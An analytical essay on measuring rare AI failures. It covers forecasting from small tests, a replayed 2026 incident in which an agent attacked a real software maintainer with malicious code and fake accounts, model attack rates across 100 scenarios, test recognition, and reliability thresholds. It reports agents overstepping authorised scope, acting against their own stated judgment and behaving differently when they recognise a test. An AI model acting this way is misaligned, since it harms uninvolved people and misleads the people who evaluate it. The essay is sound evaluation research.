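A popular chatbot answers billions of queries, so running 58 tests for every use is out of the question. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures at that scale from a small test. They start from the probability that a given query produces a bad output, which they call its elicitation probability. A query that gets a refusal in every test may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. If n queries with probabilities p₁ to pₙ each get one reply, the chance of at least one bad output is

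1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The riskiest queries often contribute most of this. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how the largest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and assume that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect this. They fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it. If Q(n) is the probability that only 1 query in n exceeds, the line implies

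−log Q(n) = C / n^b

where C and b come from the fit.

Suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁸ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴, so the exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase, Q(10,000) is 10⁻² and Q(100,000) is 10⁻¹. A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong, yet 100,000 queries would probably include one that works about one time in ten.

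The main experiment used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fifty-fold, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72 percent and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time.

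For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling replies but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly predicted in 75 percent of cases whether the riskiest query would have an elicitation probability above one half. They also varied the instructions that gave a model a role, such as sales or medical assistant, and forecast how likely it was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that choosing an answer on a test is very different from taking an action.

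The method assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that users do not adapt their queries to the model's replies. Someone trying to extract dangerous information will adapt theirs. The method also assumes that the ten riskiest test queries show how extreme queries behave. If a failure depends on a rare phrase that no test query resembles, the forecast will miss it. The forecasts have no uncertainty estimates, and the researchers could check them only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test.

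An evaluator can compute the probability of a particular sentence with one pass through the model. But the probability that an agent will do something harmful depends on the tool results it gets during the task, so an evaluator would have to estimate it from many complete runs of each task.

### Replaying an incident

When an agent has done something harmful, investigators can restart the run shortly before that point and change what the agent knows, as AISI did after an incident in July 2026. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent). At that rate, a test of one run would miss the behaviour 79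 percent of the time, and a test of five runs would miss it 31 percent of the time. The rate applies to AISI's set-up, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project run by someone unconnected with the test and created fake accounts to push for the code to be accepted. In its reasoning, it treated this person as a simulated part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

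Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run from just before the agent submitted the code. They gave the agent a summary of its earlier work, as scaffolds commonly do when the context grows too long, and simulated all later tool results. They then added between 0 and 16 corrections to the summary, in steps of two, with 25 runs at each level, or 225 runs per model. One correction made clear that the project's maintainer was outside the authorised scope, and another that the attack would have consequences for real people.

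With 16 corrections in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. The 95 percent intervals are 86 to 100 percent without the section and 3 to 31 percent with it, so chance cannot explain the difference. This is the closest the study comes to changing one fact, but the section combined a reminder that the people were real and out of scope with instructions not to attack them and to reverse what the agent had already done. The agent's notes were also contradictory, because the summary's list of next steps still included the attack.

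These intervals cover run-to-run variation for one version of the summary, but not variation from phrasing the same warning differently. At the intermediate levels, the researchers picked the corrections at random, so the results mix variation from the input with variation from the random draws.

The 100 percent in the replay and the 21 percent in the original test also measure different things. The replay starts just before the harmful step in a run that had already gone wrong, while the original runs started at the beginning of the task. A replay is useful for finding out what would have stopped the agent, but it does not show how often an agent reaches that point.

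The corrections change the information and should have changed the agent's behaviour, so they are not admissible rewordings. Mythos 5 would have scored perfectly on consistency here, which is a good reason not to treat consistency as a measure of safety.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the models directly about the situation. After about four corrections, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking when it resumed the task. Six of seven models often attacked in circumstances where they said doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap. A model's answers to questions about a situation are therefore poor evidence of what it will do there.

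The replies also contain some evidence of shared mistakes. In 90 percent of its replies about whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a planted target, although many real programmers have such a file. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 gave bad reasons less often, but the mix of reasons was often similar. A second copy of Mythos 5, asked to check the plan, might well have approved it for the same reason.

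*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes how to look for deception by combining repeated runs with a change of context. In an invented example, a user asks a model which company developed the first commercial microprocessor, and the model correctly answers Intel in all three rounds. When the user adds that they have always been loyal to AMD, the model answers AMD in all three. Guessing is unlikely because the answers are consistent within each set of three, and the correct answers rule out ignorance. These results do not establish that the model intends to deceive, since a model that tends to agree with its users would give the same answers.

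### One hundred scenarios

To see whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, with two to five runs per challenge. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
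|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

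Counting every run as a separate observation overstates how much is known about new scenarios. If the 500 runs of Mythos 5 were independent, its 60 percent result would have a margin of error of about 4 points. If the scenario alone determined the outcome, there would be only 100 observations and the margin would be about 10 points. For Opus 5.5, no failures in 300 independent runs would bound the failure rate at 1 percent. But if some scenarios always trigger the behaviour, finding no failures in 100 scenarios means that up to 3 percent of all such scenarios could plausibly trigger it.

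The two zero scores also mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of obstacles such as difficulty setting up an account, so its score may reflect a capability limit more than restraint. The score could rise in an easier environment or with a more capable successor. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that greater capability partly explains the rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

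### When the model recognises the test

Statistical bounds from test inputs apply to real inputs only if the agent behaves the same way on both. If the agent can distinguish tests from real use, that difference is another input property that may change the failure probability as much as any change in wording.

Suppose a model fails in none of 300 runs, but in 270 of them it behaves well because it recognises the test. Only the other 30 runs are informative about real use, and with no failures in 30 runs, the failure rate in real use could still plausibly be almost 10 percent. Running the same test 3,000 times would not help if the model learned to recognise it in every run.

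The newer Anthropic models in the table had much lower attack rates than Mythos 5, but they also noted much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model respects the limits it has been given. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement would carry over to real tasks. A model's writing also does not reliably show whether it has recognised a test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards about the purpose of the task, it said the task was an alignment test 45 percent of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

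Recognition can also bias results upwards. A model that classifies its targets as simulated may attack because it predicts that no one will be hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly described its tool results as fabricated in 89 percent of runs, which makes its 32 percent hard to interpret. But Mythos 5 made much the same claim about real people in July, when it was false. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting harmful behaviour in simulations as important evidence even when the model labels the situation a simulation, and I see no safer rule for evaluators.

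Models can also recognize tests outside cybersecurity. In tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, UK AISI found that every model could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when prompted to. The models did not spontaneously attempt sabotage, but the institute says this is not enough to conclude that they never would.

One response is to build tests from real traffic. Developers publish their safety tests in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI's September 2026 addendum for GPT-6.1 Sol has a section forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating internal use of its coding agent, Codex. The addendum also reports that models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76 percent of internal deployment traffic, so the belief also occurs in real use. Realistic inputs make a better sample of the range, but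 a rate in a system card is still hard to interpret unless the developer gives the number of distinct scenarios and runs of each. AISI's report lists both for every model, which allows the calculations above.

### Numerical reliability thresholds

The Princeton letter, which draws on the study by Rabanser and colleagues, proposes that agents meet reliability thresholds, set according to the consequences of failure, before companies move them from testing to real work. A chatbot that handles payments would need higher scores than an internal research assistant. Aviation and industrial control already work this way. The standard IEC 61508, for example, permits a lower probability of dangerous failure when the consequences would be worse. The letter suggests that agents doing autonomous work in critical infrastructure will probably need between 99.9 and 99.999 percent reliability, and judges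 that no current agent comes close.

Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company under commercial pressure to decide that whatever score its agent got is good enough. It also gives customers and regulators something to check, and it exposes unrealistic claims because the threshold determines how much testing is needed. If no failures are allowed, showing 99.9 percent reliability takes about 3,000 runs, and showing 99.999 percent takes about 300,000. At ten minutes a run, the larger test would take 50,000 hours of agent time. The letter also recommends retesting regularly because updates can change an agent's reliability, so a company would have to pay for these tests repeatedly.

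A reliability score can mislead people who rely on it alone. A score of 99.9 percent holds for the inputs in the test, and natural language varies far more than the sensor readings of a reactor protection system. Attackers search for inputs that cause failures instead of drawing them at random. As the letter points out, a combined failure rate also hides severity, since one failure in 1,000 could be a reply in the wrong format or a deleted database. Separate limits for each level of harm would address this, but the most serious failures are the rarest and need the largest tests.

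Developers can also pass a threshold by trying repeatedly. If an agent just below the required standard has a 5 percent chance of passing a test, a developer who submits 20 slightly different versions has a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass by luck. Regulators could limit this by requiring developers to report every attempt and by using new tasks each time.

I would use thresholds to reject agents rather than to certify them. If an agent fails 10 times in 1,000 realistic runs, it does not meet a 99.9 percent standard, however well it might do on untested inputs. Passing shows only that failures are rare on inputs like the tested ones, and only if the agent did not behave better because it recognised the test. For critical uses, I would therefore consider restricting the scope of an agent that passes and keeping a way to undo its actions, as the letter also recommends.
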